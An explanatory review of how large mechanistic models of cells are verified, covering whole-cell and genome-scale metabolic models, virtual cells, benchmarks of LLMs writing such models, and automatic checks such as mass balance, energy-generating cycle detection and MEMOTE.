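# Verifying AI-generated mechanistic models in systems biology that no scientist can fully inspect

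## Mechanistic models of cells and why some cannot be inspected

*Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium that lives in the human urogenital tract, has one of the smallest known genomes, with 525 genes. Its small genome is why it was the first organism to get a whole-cell model, a simulation meant to cover every known gene and main process of one cell through its life cycle. In *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype*, Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues (2012) built the model from more than 900 publications and included more than 1,900 measured parameters. The code fills nearly 3,000 pages, according to the review *Multi-scale models of whole cells*. *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge* reports that simulating a single cell from birth to division takes about a day on one processor core.

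Large mechanistic models are a main tool of systems biology, the study of how the molecules of a cell act together. Researchers use them to combine measurements from many laboratories and to simulate changes to a cell before trying them in real cells. Nobody can check a model this large by reading it through, and AI systems have now begun to write models too, so biologists need other grounds for relying on them.

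### One reaction as an equation

The parts of a mechanistic model stand for real things and processes, such as enzymes and reactions, and the model's behaviour follows from how those parts interact. In a model of a single reaction, for example, an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a reaction) binds the molecule it works on, called the substrate, to form a complex. The complex then either splits back into enzyme and substrate or releases the product.

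Under the law of mass action, each of these steps runs at a speed proportional to the concentrations of whatever takes part in it. Let E be the total concentration of enzyme, s that of the substrate and c that of the complex. New complex forms at the rate k₁(E − c)s. It disappears at the rate (k₂ + k₃)c, where k₂ belongs to falling apart and k₃ to releasing product. When the two rates balance, c = E·s / (K + s), with K short for (k₂ + k₃)/k₁. Product appears at the rate k₃·c, so the speed v of the whole reaction is

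v = k₃ · E · s / (K + s)

This is the Michaelis–Menten equation, and a biochemist can say what each symbol in it stands for. E is the amount of enzyme, k₃ is the number of molecules that one fully occupied enzyme converts per second, and K is the substrate concentration at which the reaction runs at half its top speed. If someone deletes the gene for the enzyme, E and v both fall to zero. The equation predicts this even if nobody has tried it.

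The form of an equation does not determine whether it is mechanistic in this sense. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* (Panikov, 2021) compares the Michaelis–Menten equation with the Monod equation, which has exactly the same form and computes a microbe's growth rate from the concentration of its food. Reference databases list Michaelis–Menten constants for each enzyme but have no such list of Monod constants, chiefly because the Monod equation treats the amount of enzyme as fixed, while a growing cell keeps changing it. In a culture short of glucose, the immediate response to extra glucose fitted the Monod equation at every feeding rate, but the fitted constants increased with the feeding rate, so they did not correspond to anything stable in the cell.

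### Three kinds of model

A genome-scale metabolic model, also called a reconstruction, lists all known metabolic reactions of an organism, links them to its genes, and can be used to compute growth. Most of these models have no rate equations. The usual method, flux balance analysis, assumes that the cell makes each internal substance exactly as fast as it uses it up. Many combinations of reaction rates meet that condition, so the computer looks for one that gives the most growth from the available food. The result does not show how the cell changes over time. The first genome-scale model of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* appeared in 2000, and its successor iML1515 covers twice as many genes, according to *Current status and applications of genome-scale metabolic models*.

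A whole-cell model adds change over time and the rest of the cell's processes, including copying DNA, making and breaking down proteins, and dividing. After modeling *M. genitalium*, the same laboratory turned to *E. coli*, which has nearly ten times as many genes. *Simultaneous cross-evaluation of heterogeneous E. coli datasets via mechanistic simulation* (Macklin, Ahn-Horst and colleagues, 2020) presented a model that covers 43% of the well-annotated *E. coli* genes. This model does not yet represent the whole cell, but it is already much larger than the completed *M. genitalium* model.

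| Model | Genes | Reactions, sub-models or equations | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| iML1515 (*E. coli* metabolism) | 1,515 | 2,719 metabolic reactions | No rate constants needed |
| *M. genitalium* whole-cell model (2012) | All annotated genes in a genome of 525 | 28 sub-models, one for each cellular process | More than 1,900 |
| *E. coli* whole-cell model (2020) | 1,214 | More than 10,000 equations | 19,119 |

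The figures for iML1515 come from *Metabolic network reconstruction and phenome analysis of the industrial microbe, Escherichia coli*, and the others come from the two papers that introduced the models. The third column mixes units because much of a whole-cell model is not a list of reactions. The parameters also differ in quality, which the counts don't show. Macklin and colleagues write that only 27.5% of the values in the *M. genitalium* model came from measurements on that organism, whereas every value in the *E. coli* model came from *E. coli*.

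Early virtual cells were mechanistic simulations (*Artificial Intelligence Virtual Cells*, 2025). Today the term "virtual cell" mostly refers to a machine-learning model trained on cell data to predict how gene activity changes after a perturbation, a deliberate change to a cell such as silencing a gene or adding a drug. *PRAXIS-VirtualCell* (2026) describes the shift as one from explicitly reconstructing a cell's mechanisms to learning its responses directly from data.

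*Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, a language model built mainly at Google DeepMind in which genes take the place of words. The researchers trained CellGemma on more than 564 million profiles, each a record of gene activity in one cell, and then tuned it on 15,905 perturbations. They subtracted the average response of the cells and trained the model on what remained, so that it would learn the effects particular to a given drug or gene.

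A virtual cell of this kind is usually not a mechanistic model. *AROMA* (2026) says that the leading ones generally lack mechanistic explanations a human could interpret. They belong in the same discussion because researchers use them, as they would a mechanistic model, to predict what a cell will do if a gene is silenced. They are also the least readable case, so any check that works on them cannot depend on reading the model.

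### Too many parts, or parts without meaning

Each line of iML1515 is simple. One describes the conversion of glucose 6-phosphate into fructose 6-phosphate and names the gene for the enzyme that does it, which a student with a textbook could check in a few minutes. A whole model is hard to inspect because it has so many entries. The *E. coli* whole-cell model has 19,119 parameter values. If a biologist spent ten minutes on each, about enough to look up the measurement behind it, the job would take nearly 3,200 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. *Technologies for whole‐cell modeling* adds that a single researcher can hardly understand and integrate all the information about a cell.

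Even if a team shared the work, going through the values one at a time would miss conflicts between them. For *M. genitalium*, the measured mass of DNA per cell was less than a third of the chromosome's mass calculated from its sequence. Both figures were in the literature, and neither looks odd alone. Effects are also spread across many parts of a model. When Macklin and colleagues wanted to know which values mattered most for growth in their *E. coli* model, they had to change many at once to see any effect. They ran 20,000 short simulations, each with a random tenth of the values raised or lowered fivefold.

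A virtual cell is hard to inspect for a different reason. Each of its parameters is a neural network weight that scales one signal on its way to the next unit, and no enzyme or reaction rate corresponds to it. A biologist would learn nothing about the cell from studying a single weight, even for years. Size is a lesser problem. C2S-Scale 27B, one of CellGemma's rivals, has 27 billion parameters, more than a million times as many as the *E. coli* whole-cell model, but a much smaller network would be just as unreadable.

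Some virtual cell models are designed to be easier to interpret. *VCLMU* (2026) describes a virtual cell whose internal state consists of "latent mechanism units", each tied to a set of genes. Perturbations act on these units, and the paper reports that the units line up with known biological response programmes. This match is an empirical finding about the trained model, whereas the E in the Michaelis–Menten equation stands for an amount of enzyme by definition. *VCWorld* (2025) instead supplies a written chain of reasoning with every prediction about a drug. A biologist can look up the facts in that chain, but it is harder to establish whether the chain produced the prediction.

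### Epistemic opacity

Part of this problem is epistemic opacity, a term Humphreys (2009) uses in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know them all, given their nature. Humphreys holds that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they run too many steps too fast for any person or group to follow.

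The definition concerns the run that leads from the model to its output, not the model's text. Someone who had read all 3,000 pages of the *M. genitalium* code would still have the run to inspect. One simulated life cycle repeats a one-second step thousands of times, and proteins collide on the chromosome more than 30,000 times during that cycle. Karr and colleagues simulated over 3,000 cells.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that the definition leaves too much open, especially what counts as a relevant element. If the elements are large, such as the state of the whole cell at each hour, a scientist can know them all, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are tiny, such as single additions, it is doubtful that each of them matters. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had proposed to repair the definition by calling a simulation opaque if nobody can check its correctness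 by hand. Beisbart finds this clearer but still too narrow, since it leaves out understanding, and instead calls a method opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, also argues that opacity comes in degrees.

For models of cells, it is more useful to treat opacity as a matter of degree. Whole-cell models and virtual cells both count as opaque on Humphreys's definition, but researchers can find out much more about how a whole-cell model produces its results. Karr and colleagues noticed that their simulated cells took different times to complete a life cycle. They split the cycle into its stages and found that the time needed to start copying the DNA varied by 64% from cell to cell, and the copying itself by 39%, while the whole cycle varied by only 9%. Cells that started copying late made up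 time afterwards, and the team traced this effect to metabolism. No one followed every step of those runs, but the team could investigate the result because the model had stages, molecules and rates to examine. With a network of unlabelled weights, researchers mostly have to answer the same question from outside, by changing the inputs and observing the outputs.

### Verification, calibration and validation

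Modellers use "verify" more narrowly than in everyday speech, where it means any kind of checking. The *M. genitalium* model illustrates how they use separate terms for different kinds of checking.

**Verification** means checking that a model is built and computed as specified. The 28 sub-models all draw on the same stock of molecules, so one sensible test is whether, in any one-second step, they together use more of a substance than the simulated cell contains. Another is whether shorter steps give the same result. Neither test compares the model with a real bacterium. Beisbart points out that scientists also simulate imaginary worlds, such as one with an altered law of gravity. Such a simulation can be computed correctly or incorrectly even though there is nothing real to compare it with.

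**Calibration** means adjusting a model's parameters until it matches chosen data. Karr and colleagues adjusted parameter values until the sub-models were consistent with one another, then simulated 128 cells and compared them with the training data. The cell's doubling time and chemical make-up agreed with observation, and the match for gene expression was fair (R² = 0.68, where 1 would be perfect). They write that they "verified" this agreement, using the word in its everyday sense. A good match with training data is mostly evidence that the fitting worked.

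**Validation** means checking that a model agrees with the real system for its intended use. It is best done with **held-out data**, which are measurements kept for testing and not used to build or adjust the model. Karr and colleagues compared predicted concentrations of 39 metabolites, the small molecules of metabolism, with data not used to build their model. Every prediction covered by an older compilation fell within a factor of ten of the measured value, as did 70% of those covered by a more recent study. This is real validation but not very strict, because a factor of ten is a wide margin and the measurements came from *E. coli*, a different species. Data also stop being held out once a model is adjusted to fit them. If the team had adjusted the model to correct the 30% of predictions that missed, the same measurements would have become calibration data, and a better score on them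 would have meant little.

Even a good score on held-out data should be compared with a **baseline**, a simple prediction that a useful model should beat. For the metabolites, one could assign all 39 the same typical concentration and count how many measured values fall within a factor of ten of it. If 60% did, the model's 70% would look much less impressive.

Virtual cells have had trouble outperforming simple baselines. Wang and colleagues tested CellGemma and eight other methods in 32 held-out settings against a baseline that predicts the average response of the cell population. Variation between repeated experiments limits how accurate any model can be, so they scored each method by the share of the achievable signal it recovered. The baseline recovered 33%, the best earlier model with coverage similar to CellGemma's recovered 31%, and CellGemma recovered 49%.

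## How well AI systems write biological models

Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can write prose and code, can write mechanistic models with enzymes and reactions that a biologist can look up. Newer virtual cells such as CellGemma instead learn from measurements and have no named reactions. Using LLMs to write mechanistic models could save a lot of work. A mechanistic model of many interacting cells typically takes months of literature research, according to *Intelligent Tool Orchestration for Rapid Mechanistic Model Prototyping* (2025), which describes LLM agents that build such models with existing software. In tests so far, LLMs have recalled many of the right parts, but the models assembled from them have often behaved wrongly.

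### From a gene list to a running model

The LLM usually starts from a list of genes or a published paper and writes out reactions in a fixed format, each with a source, a target and an effect. For example, one entry might record that EGF, a growth factor, stimulates its receptor EGFR. Ordinary software converts the entries into equations and simulates them. If the simulation crashes, some systems send the error message back to the LLM, which corrects the model and tries again.

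In *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models*, Tewari, Dahl and colleagues (2026) tested this procedure without the repair step, using GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI), Gemini 3.0 Pro (Google) and Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic). They worked mainly with three signalling networks, in which proteins relay signals from the surface of a cell to its genes. One describes how heart muscle cells enlarge under stress (hypertrophy), one how fibroblasts, the cells that produce scar tissue, become active, and one how heart cells respond to stretching (mechanosignalling). Researchers had built all three by hand from the literature, then tested them on experiments they had not used to build them.

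The team gave each LLM the names of all the genes and other components in a network. The LLM worked through the list twenty components at a time, naming direct interactions and marking each as stimulating or inhibiting. Each LLM did this ten times for each network, generating 90 networks in all. A program called Netflux then turned these networks into differential equations that need no measured rate constants, so a list of interactions is enough to run a simulation. The team compared the simulated responses to perturbations, such as adding a hormone, with published experiments.

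| Network | Reactions recovered by LLMs | Experiments | Correct predictions, LLM-written models | Correct predictions, curated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertrophy | 38–64% | 114 | 6–33% | 95% |
| Fibroblast activation | 24–60% | 83 | 17–22% | 82% |
| Mechanosignalling | 29–65% | 171 | 6–15% | about 78% |

None of the LLM-written models predicted responses better than random guessing would. If each response can be an increase, a decrease or no change, a random guess will be right about a third of the time.

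The results for metabolism looked different at first. Tewari and colleagues repeated the exercise with a small model of the core metabolism of *E. coli*, which has 95 reactions. The LLMs had to write the 66 reactions that belong to named genes, including the exact substances and quantities involved, and they recovered between 64% and 91% of them. The team added the remaining reactions, such as those that bring food into the cell, and used flux balance analysis to compute whether each model could grow on 14 different carbon sources, including glucose and acetate. Most of the models had no workable solution or predicted no growth on any source, but a few of those written by Gemini and Claude predicted growth almost as well as the curated model.

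### Why the right parts do not make a working model

A signal can cross a network only if every link on its route is present. Suppose an LLM recovers each link with 60% probability, and a signal has to pass through five links. If the misses are independent, the LLM will recover the whole route about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Real networks have alternative routes, which make the signal more likely to get through.

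The LLMs were good at the first steps, where hormones and growth factors bind to their receptors, and at relay chains that many types of cell share. But they were worse at the last steps, where the signal changes the activity of particular genes in heart cells, and biologists often measure those steps. In a classic experiment on heart muscle cells, the hormone angiotensin II or the drug isoproterenol raises the activity of some genes, lowers that of others and makes the cells larger. The curated model predicts this whole pattern, while the LLM-written ones reproduced only a little of it.

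Metabolic models are even more sensitive to omissions, because flux balance analysis requires each internal substance to be consumed as fast as it is produced. GPT-5.2 Pro missed the reactions of phosphoglycerate kinase and phosphoglycerate mutase, two neighbouring steps in glycolysis, the pathway that breaks down glucose. Without the kinase reaction, nothing consumes the product of the step before it, so that step's rate must be zero and carbon from glucose cannot reach the rest of metabolism. Growth on acetate also fails, because a cell living on acetate makes its sugars by running the same steps backwards. Missing these two reactions out of 66 lowers the recovery score by only 3 percentage points, but it can stop growth completely.

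The scoring could also miss errors in reaction direction. When Tewari and colleagues counted recovered reactions, they ignored whether the LLM had marked a reaction as reversible, but they used that mark in the simulation. A reaction could therefore count as recovered and still block growth because it ran in only one direction. The team suggests that gaps in key pathways explain much of the failure, in signalling as well as metabolism.

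### What the test left out

The LLMs in this test could not search the literature and were never shown how their models behaved. After each batch of genes, the researchers just thanked the LLM and asked it to do the same for the next batch. All three LLMs have since been superseded. Tewari and colleagues suggest a more elaborate set-up in which some agents propose reactions and others criticise them. Their figures are therefore best read as a measure of plain prompting in early 2026.

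The test was too easy in one respect, because the LLMs received a list of exactly which genes belonged in the network. A biologist studying a poorly known process has no such list. One reviewer of the paper wanted the team to add irrelevant genes and see whether the LLMs would leave them out. Tewari and colleagues replied that nobody can be certain which genes are irrelevant, because biological networks are never completely known.

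The same gap in knowledge affects the reactions that the LLMs added. The team counted a reaction as false if the curated network did not contain it, but the three signalling networks date from 2012 to 2017, and biologists may have discovered some of the extra reactions since. Claude and GPT proposed many of the same extra reactions, perhaps because both had picked up newer findings or because both had learned the same mistake from the same literature. Someone would have to check each reaction to find out.

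The missing reactions are easier to interpret. Across all 30 attempts at the hypertrophy network, 33 of its 191 connections never appear, so asking again or combining the LLMs would not have closed the gap. The team also showed that some common scores are not very informative here. The network has 106 components and so 11,236 possible connections, nearly all of them absent, which means an empty network would classify 98% of them correctly.

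The team removed every reaction that the curated network lacked before testing the models' predictions. This protected the models from the LLMs' errors but also discarded any correct additions. When the team repeated the tests with the full networks, the results for hypertrophy and mechanosignalling barely improved and sometimes got worse, but the fibroblast models did much better. Claude and GPT had written networks with more connections than the curated ones, and Tewari and colleagues think this may have helped. Extra connections give a signal more ways to reach its target even if they don't exist in a real cell, so the higher score is weak evidence that those connections are real.

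### Models that run but are wrong

In *Benchmarking LLMs for automated systems biology model replication*, Zardo, Lauria and Tomasoni (2026) tested a system at the Italian research centre COSBI meant to rebuild a model from the paper that describes it. One agent writes the model, the system simulates it, and a second agent uses any error messages to correct it. Their test set, SBMLLM-Bench, consists of 75 papers whose models already have a version in Systems Biology Markup Language (SBML), a standard file format for biological models. They tried six LLMs and ran each paper three times.

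With the best LLM, Gemini 3.0 Pro, 97% of the models ran but only 34.5% reproduced the published results. A model counted as reproducing them if at least one of its simulated curves was, on average, within a factor of two of the expert version, so a model with one good curve and twenty bad ones could pass. The repair step explains much of the gap. A missing bracket produces an error message that the second agent can act on, but a rate constant that is ten times too high usually produces a smooth, plausible curve and no error message.

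The LLMs failed partly because modellers often put essential details in supplementary files instead of the paper itself. Without access to these files, the LLMs' average success rate dropped from 23.3% to 8.7%. Newer LLMs did better than older ones from the same company, by 9.3% for Google and 4% for OpenAI.

*NIMMGen* (Guan, Datta and colleagues, 2026) shows this sort of error in code. In its benchmark, NIMM, an LLM writes the mechanistic part of a model and a neural network estimates its parameters from data. The models cover epidemics, tumours and metal alloys, not networks inside cells, but the task is similar. With plain prompting, as many as 12 of 20 programs crashed. Some of the others ran but were what the paper calls "mathematically valid yet semantically incorrect".

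In one example, an LLM wrote an epidemic model that divides people into groups, including the exposed, the infectious and the removed, who can no longer catch or spread the disease. Exposed people can move straight to the removed group by two unrelated routes, so it is unclear what either route's rate stands for. For one of these routes, the printed code also adds people to the removed group without subtracting them from the exposed group, so it counts them twice. In another example, the LLM treated a rate parameter as an absolute number of people.

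Guan and colleagues attribute biologically implausible models to how the systems choose between candidates. The systems look for a match to recorded case numbers, and an implausible route between disease stages can improve that match as well as a plausible one. Automatic checks can detect mismatched units or people who appear from nowhere, but they cannot establish whether exposed people recover without becoming infectious, which depends on the disease. The team's own system includes an agent that screens models for physical plausibility, though the team lists better ways to verify this as future work.

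The team also tried a check that does not require reading the code. It used the best model its system had written for COVID-19 in Bogotá to simulate social distancing of different strengths from day 270. Stronger distancing gave lower peaks and fewer cases, as it should. A model that failed this test would clearly be wrong, but many wrong models would pass it, and there is no record of what distancing would have done in Bogotá.

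### Finding reactions by experiment

*Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SciGym, a benchmark that tests whether LLMs can work out an unknown pathway rather than recall a known one. Duan, Lu and colleagues took 350 published models from the BioModels database, deleted all the reactions and replaced the names of the substances with random codes so that an LLM could not simply recognise the system. The LLM then had to recover the reactions through simulated experiments. It could choose the starting amount of a substance, see how the concentrations of all substances changed over time, and analyse the results with its own Python code. It had up to 20 rounds before it had to submit a model.

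Duan and colleagues tested six LLMs on the 137 smallest systems, each with fewer than ten reactions. The best overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 32% of the reactions when only the starting substances and products had to match, and 17% when the modifiers had to match as well. A modifier, such as an enzyme, changes the speed of a reaction without being used up. A model that leaves out an enzyme cannot predict the effect of deleting its gene. Modifiers are hard to find because the LLM has to vary the right substance and notice that some other reaction speeds up or slows down, whereas the curves directly show which substances appear and disappear.

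The LLMs did worse on larger systems. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the error in the simulated curves (where zero is a perfect match) rose from about 0.1 with two reactions to about 0.55 with ten. The errors also grew when the researchers changed the starting concentrations, which suggests that the LLMs had partly fitted the curves they had seen. Still, all six LLMs did better with experiments than when they had to answer straight away, so they did learn something from the data.

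These LLMs date from early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do. But the conditions were favourable, because the simulated measurements had no noise and covered every substance at many points in time, which is rarely true in a laboratory. Duan and colleagues also did not check whether the submitted rate equations had the right form.

Newer systems fit curves far better, and their main weakness is now the form of their equations. *LLM-ACES* (2026) presents a system that chooses which data to collect next as it searches for equations. On 122 test systems, its typical error was several orders of magnitude below that of its competitors, according to figures from the paper quoted by OpenTrain AI. But it found equations of the correct form in only 46.2% of cases in one collection and 52.4% in the other. With limited data, different equations can fit equally well.

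### Using text to rule out wrong equations

If data alone cannot pick out the right equations, knowledge from the literature may help. Teddy Lazebnik of the University of Haifa and colleagues built a system called MEDA that extracts variables and constraints from scientific papers and then searches for equations consistent with them. Ynetnews' *Newton, Meet AI* reports a test on 12 systems, from predator and prey populations to the healing of chronic wounds. Five mathematicians rated the biological plausibility of the equations at about 0.97 for the full system and about 0.60 for models based on data alone. These ratings would be more convincing if they came from biologists who study these systems. In the wound model, extra data points produced equations that fit the curve perfectly but did not reflect the real medical mechanism.

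In *Read Before You Fit*, Banerjee and Rahman (2026) measured the effect of text more directly, on four published models of inflammation and immune regulation. Their system, P2C, turns a written description of the biology into formal constraints and discards equations that violate them before it fits any numbers. They compared the form of the resulting equations with that of the published ones. The constraints reduced the worst error in form by almost two thirds on clean data (from 1.397 to 0.499) and by more than nine tenths on noisy data (from 13.096 to 1.095). Text therefore helped most when the data were noisy, as biological data usually are.

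Data on individual patients or animals are often unavailable. *LLM-Guided ODE Discovery and Parameter Inference from Small-Cohort Aggregate Data* (2026) describes an agent based on GPT-5.2 that proposes equations and adjusts their parameters using only summary statistics for a group. The agent performed about as well as methods given the full measurements.

This approach depends on what biologists have already written. A description of how inflammation works can rule out equations that contradict it, but if the description is wrong, it may rule out the correct equations. The approach has little text to draw on for a mechanism that nobody has described yet.

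### LLMs that curate or run existing models

LLMs can also help check large existing models for errors. In *Reconstruction of human metabolic models with large language models*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT to check Human1, a genome-scale metabolic model of human cells. GPT compared 26,246 gene-reaction pairs with database descriptions of what each gene does. It judged 7,774 consistent and 2,195 inconsistent. For the other 16,277 (62%), the descriptions were too vague or incomplete to decide.

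People then reviewed the flagged pairs and overturned 210, so about 90% of the LLM's flags were correct. That is a good rate for a first screening, but it does not measure how many errors remain among the pairs the LLM accepted. The screening reduced the manual work from 26,246 pairs to 2,195. The improved model, Human2, has 12,931 reactions, and its curators accept a change only if it passes a set of automatic tests.

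Deep learning can also help build such models without relying on text. *AlphaGEM enables precise genome-scale metabolic modelling by integrating protein structure alignment* (Han, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) combines protein structure comparisons with deep learning to build genome-scale metabolic models.

Other agents leave the model as it is and run it for the user. *Talk2Biomodels* (2025) lets people explore existing SBML models by asking questions in plain language. *MechAInistic* (Loecker, Puraja and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with genome-scale metabolic models. One agent plans the analysis and another reviews it, then the system runs the model and writes a report. The team applied it to immune cells from healthy people and from patients with rheumatoid arthritis or multiple sclerosis. For arthritis, it proposed the experimental drug devimistat as a hypothesis to investigate.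 For multiple sclerosis, it proposed ivosidenib, which US regulators have already approved for another use.

A badly chosen analysis, such as a comparison under the wrong nutrient conditions, is a bigger worry here than an invented reaction, because people built the underlying models. Loecker and colleagues developed and evaluated MechAInistic on the same two cases, so its performance on new questions is unknown.

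## Automatic checks of internal consistency

A computer can find some errors in a model without any experiment, because the model breaks a rule of its file format or a law of physics. It can check a model of any size for these errors, whether a person or an AI wrote it. These checks are verification in the narrow sense. Most of them need named substances and reactions, so they work on the models that LLMs write but not on virtual cells such as CellGemma.

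### File format and units

Software must be able to read a model before it can check it. *The Systems Biology Markup Language (SBML)* (Hucka, Bergmann and colleagues, 2019) sets out the rules for a valid SBML file, and the online SBML validator applies them. The validator tests whether a file's names are used consistently, its formulas are well formed and its units agree. For example, if a model measures a concentration in millimoles per litre and time in seconds, every term in the equation for that concentration's rate of change must be in millimoles per litre per second.

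*Countering reproducibility issues in mathematical models with software engineering techniques* lists mistakes in a published model of the atrioventricular node, the tissue that passes the heartbeat from the upper chambers to the lower ones. Some rate constants had values per millisecond although the model measured time in seconds, which made those steps a thousand times too slow. A unit check can catch this if the modeller has declared the units of every constant. The published equations also had several wrong signs and a constant of 0.1266 that should have been 0.01266. A unit check misses these mistakes because they don't change the units. The validator's developers warn on its web page that passing "does not guarantee correctness".

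### Mass and charge balance

A chemical reaction cannot create or destroy atoms or electric charge, so a program can check a model by using each substance's formula and charge to compare the totals on the two sides of every reaction. For example, ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell, releases energy when it reacts with water to form ADP, phosphate and a proton. If the modeller leaves out the water, the products have two more hydrogen atoms and one more oxygen atom than the reactants.

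*Isolating structural errors in reaction networks in systems biology* (Shin and Hellerstein, 2020) points out that many modellers leave water out of reactions on purpose, because a cell always has plenty of it. A mass imbalance is therefore not always a mistake. The mass-balance check also depends on complete chemical formulas. In memote, a widely used testing program, a reaction fails if any of its substances has no formula.

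Signalling models are harder to check by counting atoms because their substances are often large proteins. If a reaction loses a molecule of the protein MAPK, the program reports about 3,000 missing atoms, and the modeller has to work out which molecule they belonged to. Shin and Hellerstein suggest counting larger pieces instead, such as whole proteins and phosphate groups, so that the program would report one missing MAPK.

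### Whether any set of masses fits

Even without formulas, a program can test whether any masses at all would make the reactions balance. If none would, the model has a stoichiometric inconsistency, a type of error that Gevorgyan, Poolman and Fell (2008), in *Detection of stoichiometric inconsistencies in biomolecular models*, showed how to detect. The test uses the stoichiometric matrix S, a table with a row for each substance and a column for each reaction. Each entry is the number of molecules of that substance the reaction makes, with a minus sign if it uses them up. The model is consistent if there is a list of masses m such that

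Sᵀm = 0, with every mass in m greater than zero

Sᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. Each line of the equation then covers one reaction and requires its products to weigh as much as its starting materials.

Take a model with two reactions, A → B and B → 2A. The two lines are

m_B − m_A = 0

2m_A − m_B = 0

Suppose a model contains the reactions A → B and B → 2A. If both conserve mass, the first gives m_B = m_A and the second gives m_B = 2m_A, so both masses must be zero. No real molecule has zero mass, so at least one of the reactions is wrong. The test does not show which one, because the second might really be B → A, or the first might be 2A → B.

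For large models, programs solve the same problem by linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy many linear conditions at once. They leave out reactions that modellers never meant to balance, such as those that bring nutrients into the cell (*PSAMM* describes one such program). Shin and Hellerstein ran the test on 826 curated models from the BioModels database, and 158 (19%) failed.

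One of the models that failed has 827 reactions, but three are enough to show the contradiction. The first joins substances c10 and c154 to make c160, so c160 must be heavier than c154. The other two convert c160, c86 and c154 into each other in a one-to-one ratio, so all three must weigh the same. Shin and Hellerstein wrote a program that finds small sets of conflicting reactions like these, averaging four to six per set. A biologist then needs to look only at those reactions, which is a great help when nobody can read through the whole model.

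The test misses some obvious errors. For example, the reaction ATP → ADP loses a phosphate group, but a model with only this reaction passes because the test allows the two substances to have equal masses. Checking that the chemical formulas balance would catch the error.

### Blocked reactions and energy from nothing

A blocked reaction can never run in the model, even when the cell can take up and release every substance the model allows. A program finds these reactions by maximising the rate of each reaction in turn and listing those that stay at zero. The usual cause is a nearby gap in the network, such as the missing glycolysis steps in the LLM-written models of *E. coli*.

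The opposite error is a set of reactions that runs when it should not. In an energy-generating cycle, a few reactions together recharge ATP or a similar molecule without using any food. Fritzemeier, Hartleb and colleagues (2017), in *Erroneous energy-generating cycles in published genome scale metabolic networks*, tested for these cycles with a variant of flux balance analysis. They added a reaction d that spends ATP, shut off all uptake of nutrients, and computed how fast d could run:

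maximise v_d, subject to Sv = 0 and v_i = 0 for every reaction i that exchanges substances with the outside

Here v is the list of reaction rates, and the rates inside the cell must also stay within set limits. A starved cell cannot keep spending ATP, so the answer should be zero. If it is positive, the model contains a cycle that makes energy from nothing. The team repeated the test for 13 other energy-carrying molecules and for the difference in protons across a membrane, which also stores energy.

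| Database | How researchers built the models | Models tested | Models with an energy-generating cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiGG | Mostly by hand | 79 | 3 (4%) |
| MetaNetX | Collected from various databases | 76 | 50 (66%) |
| ModelSEED | Automatically from genome sequences | 195 | 185 (95%) |

One of the simplest cycles involves three carriers in the cell membrane. The first moves one malate and two protons out of the cell. The second brings the malate back in with a sodium ion, and the third sends the sodium out and lets one proton in. After one round, malate and sodium are back where they started, but one proton has moved out. In the model, that proton can flow back in through ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP from such flows, and the cycle can start again. Every step conserves atoms, so the cycle passes a balance check.

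These cycles distort predictions. When Fritzemeier and colleagues removed them, the maximum growth rate dropped in 206 of 223 models, usually by more than 25%. In a draft model of the bacterium *Shewanella oneidensis*, ATP production reached the software's limit of 1,000 units. It fell to 31.3 after the modellers corrected the directions of 92 reactions, according to *Reconstruction of a Genome-Scale Metabolic Network for Shewanella oneidensis MR-1*.

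Combining reactions from many sources can also produce impossible results. *Unveiling Metabolic Engineering Strategies by Quantitative Heterologous Pathway Design* started from a network that pools the reactions of 108 models in BiGG. This network turned one molecule of glucose into 100 molecules of acetate. Glucose has six carbon atoms and acetate has two, so one molecule of glucose has enough carbon for at most three molecules of acetate. An LLM that assembles a model from many papers could easily cause the same problem.

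Automatic repair is possible but needs supervision. Fritzemeier and colleagues used an algorithm that searches for the smallest set of reactions to switch off, and it removed all the cycles from 223 of the 238 faulty models. At first, its solutions often switched off ATP synthase. That breaks most of the cycles, but the model can then no longer make ATP by respiration the way the real organism does. The team had to forbid this solution and run the search again.

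### MEMOTE

Lieven, Beber and colleagues built MEMOTE, a package that runs many of these tests on genome-scale metabolic models (*MEMOTE for standardized genome-scale metabolic model testing*, 2020). It also tests whether a model can grow and make the building blocks of a cell, and whether its parts have standard labels that link them to databases. The team ran it on 10,780 models from seven collections.

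About 70% of the published models had at least one substance that violated conservation of mass. Models from automated pipelines were consistent, except for one older collection that relied on faulty reaction data. LLM-written models may still be inconsistent, because an LLM writes each equation itself, whereas the pipelines pick reactions from databases.

Blocked reactions made up 20–30% of the reactions in several collections. Lieven and colleagues consider this a sign of poor quality only when the share is very large, such as more than half. A reaction may be blocked because biologists have not yet discovered the next step. Deleting it would lower the share of blocked reactions but make the model less complete.

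MEMOTE also combines its results into one score, which gives consistency more weight than most labels. The score can still rise without any change to the biology. According to *BiGG Models 2020*, the average score for that database's models in one file format rose from 40% to 58% between two releases, largely because of better labels. The separate test results are more informative than the combined score. MEMOTE can rerun its tests after every edit and keep a history, so a team that lets an LLM revise a model can see which edit introduced an error.

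### Reproducing published results

A model can be consistent and still fail to produce the results in its own paper. *Reproducibility in systems biology modelling* (Tiwari, Kananathan and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to reproduce 455 published ordinary differential equation models from 152 journals. The curators wrote most of the models in SBML from the papers' descriptions and checked the other 66, which the original modellers had submitted in SBML, against the papers. They then ran each model in software different from the original. A model counted as reproducible if it matched at least one of the main simulation figures. The work took about a week per model.

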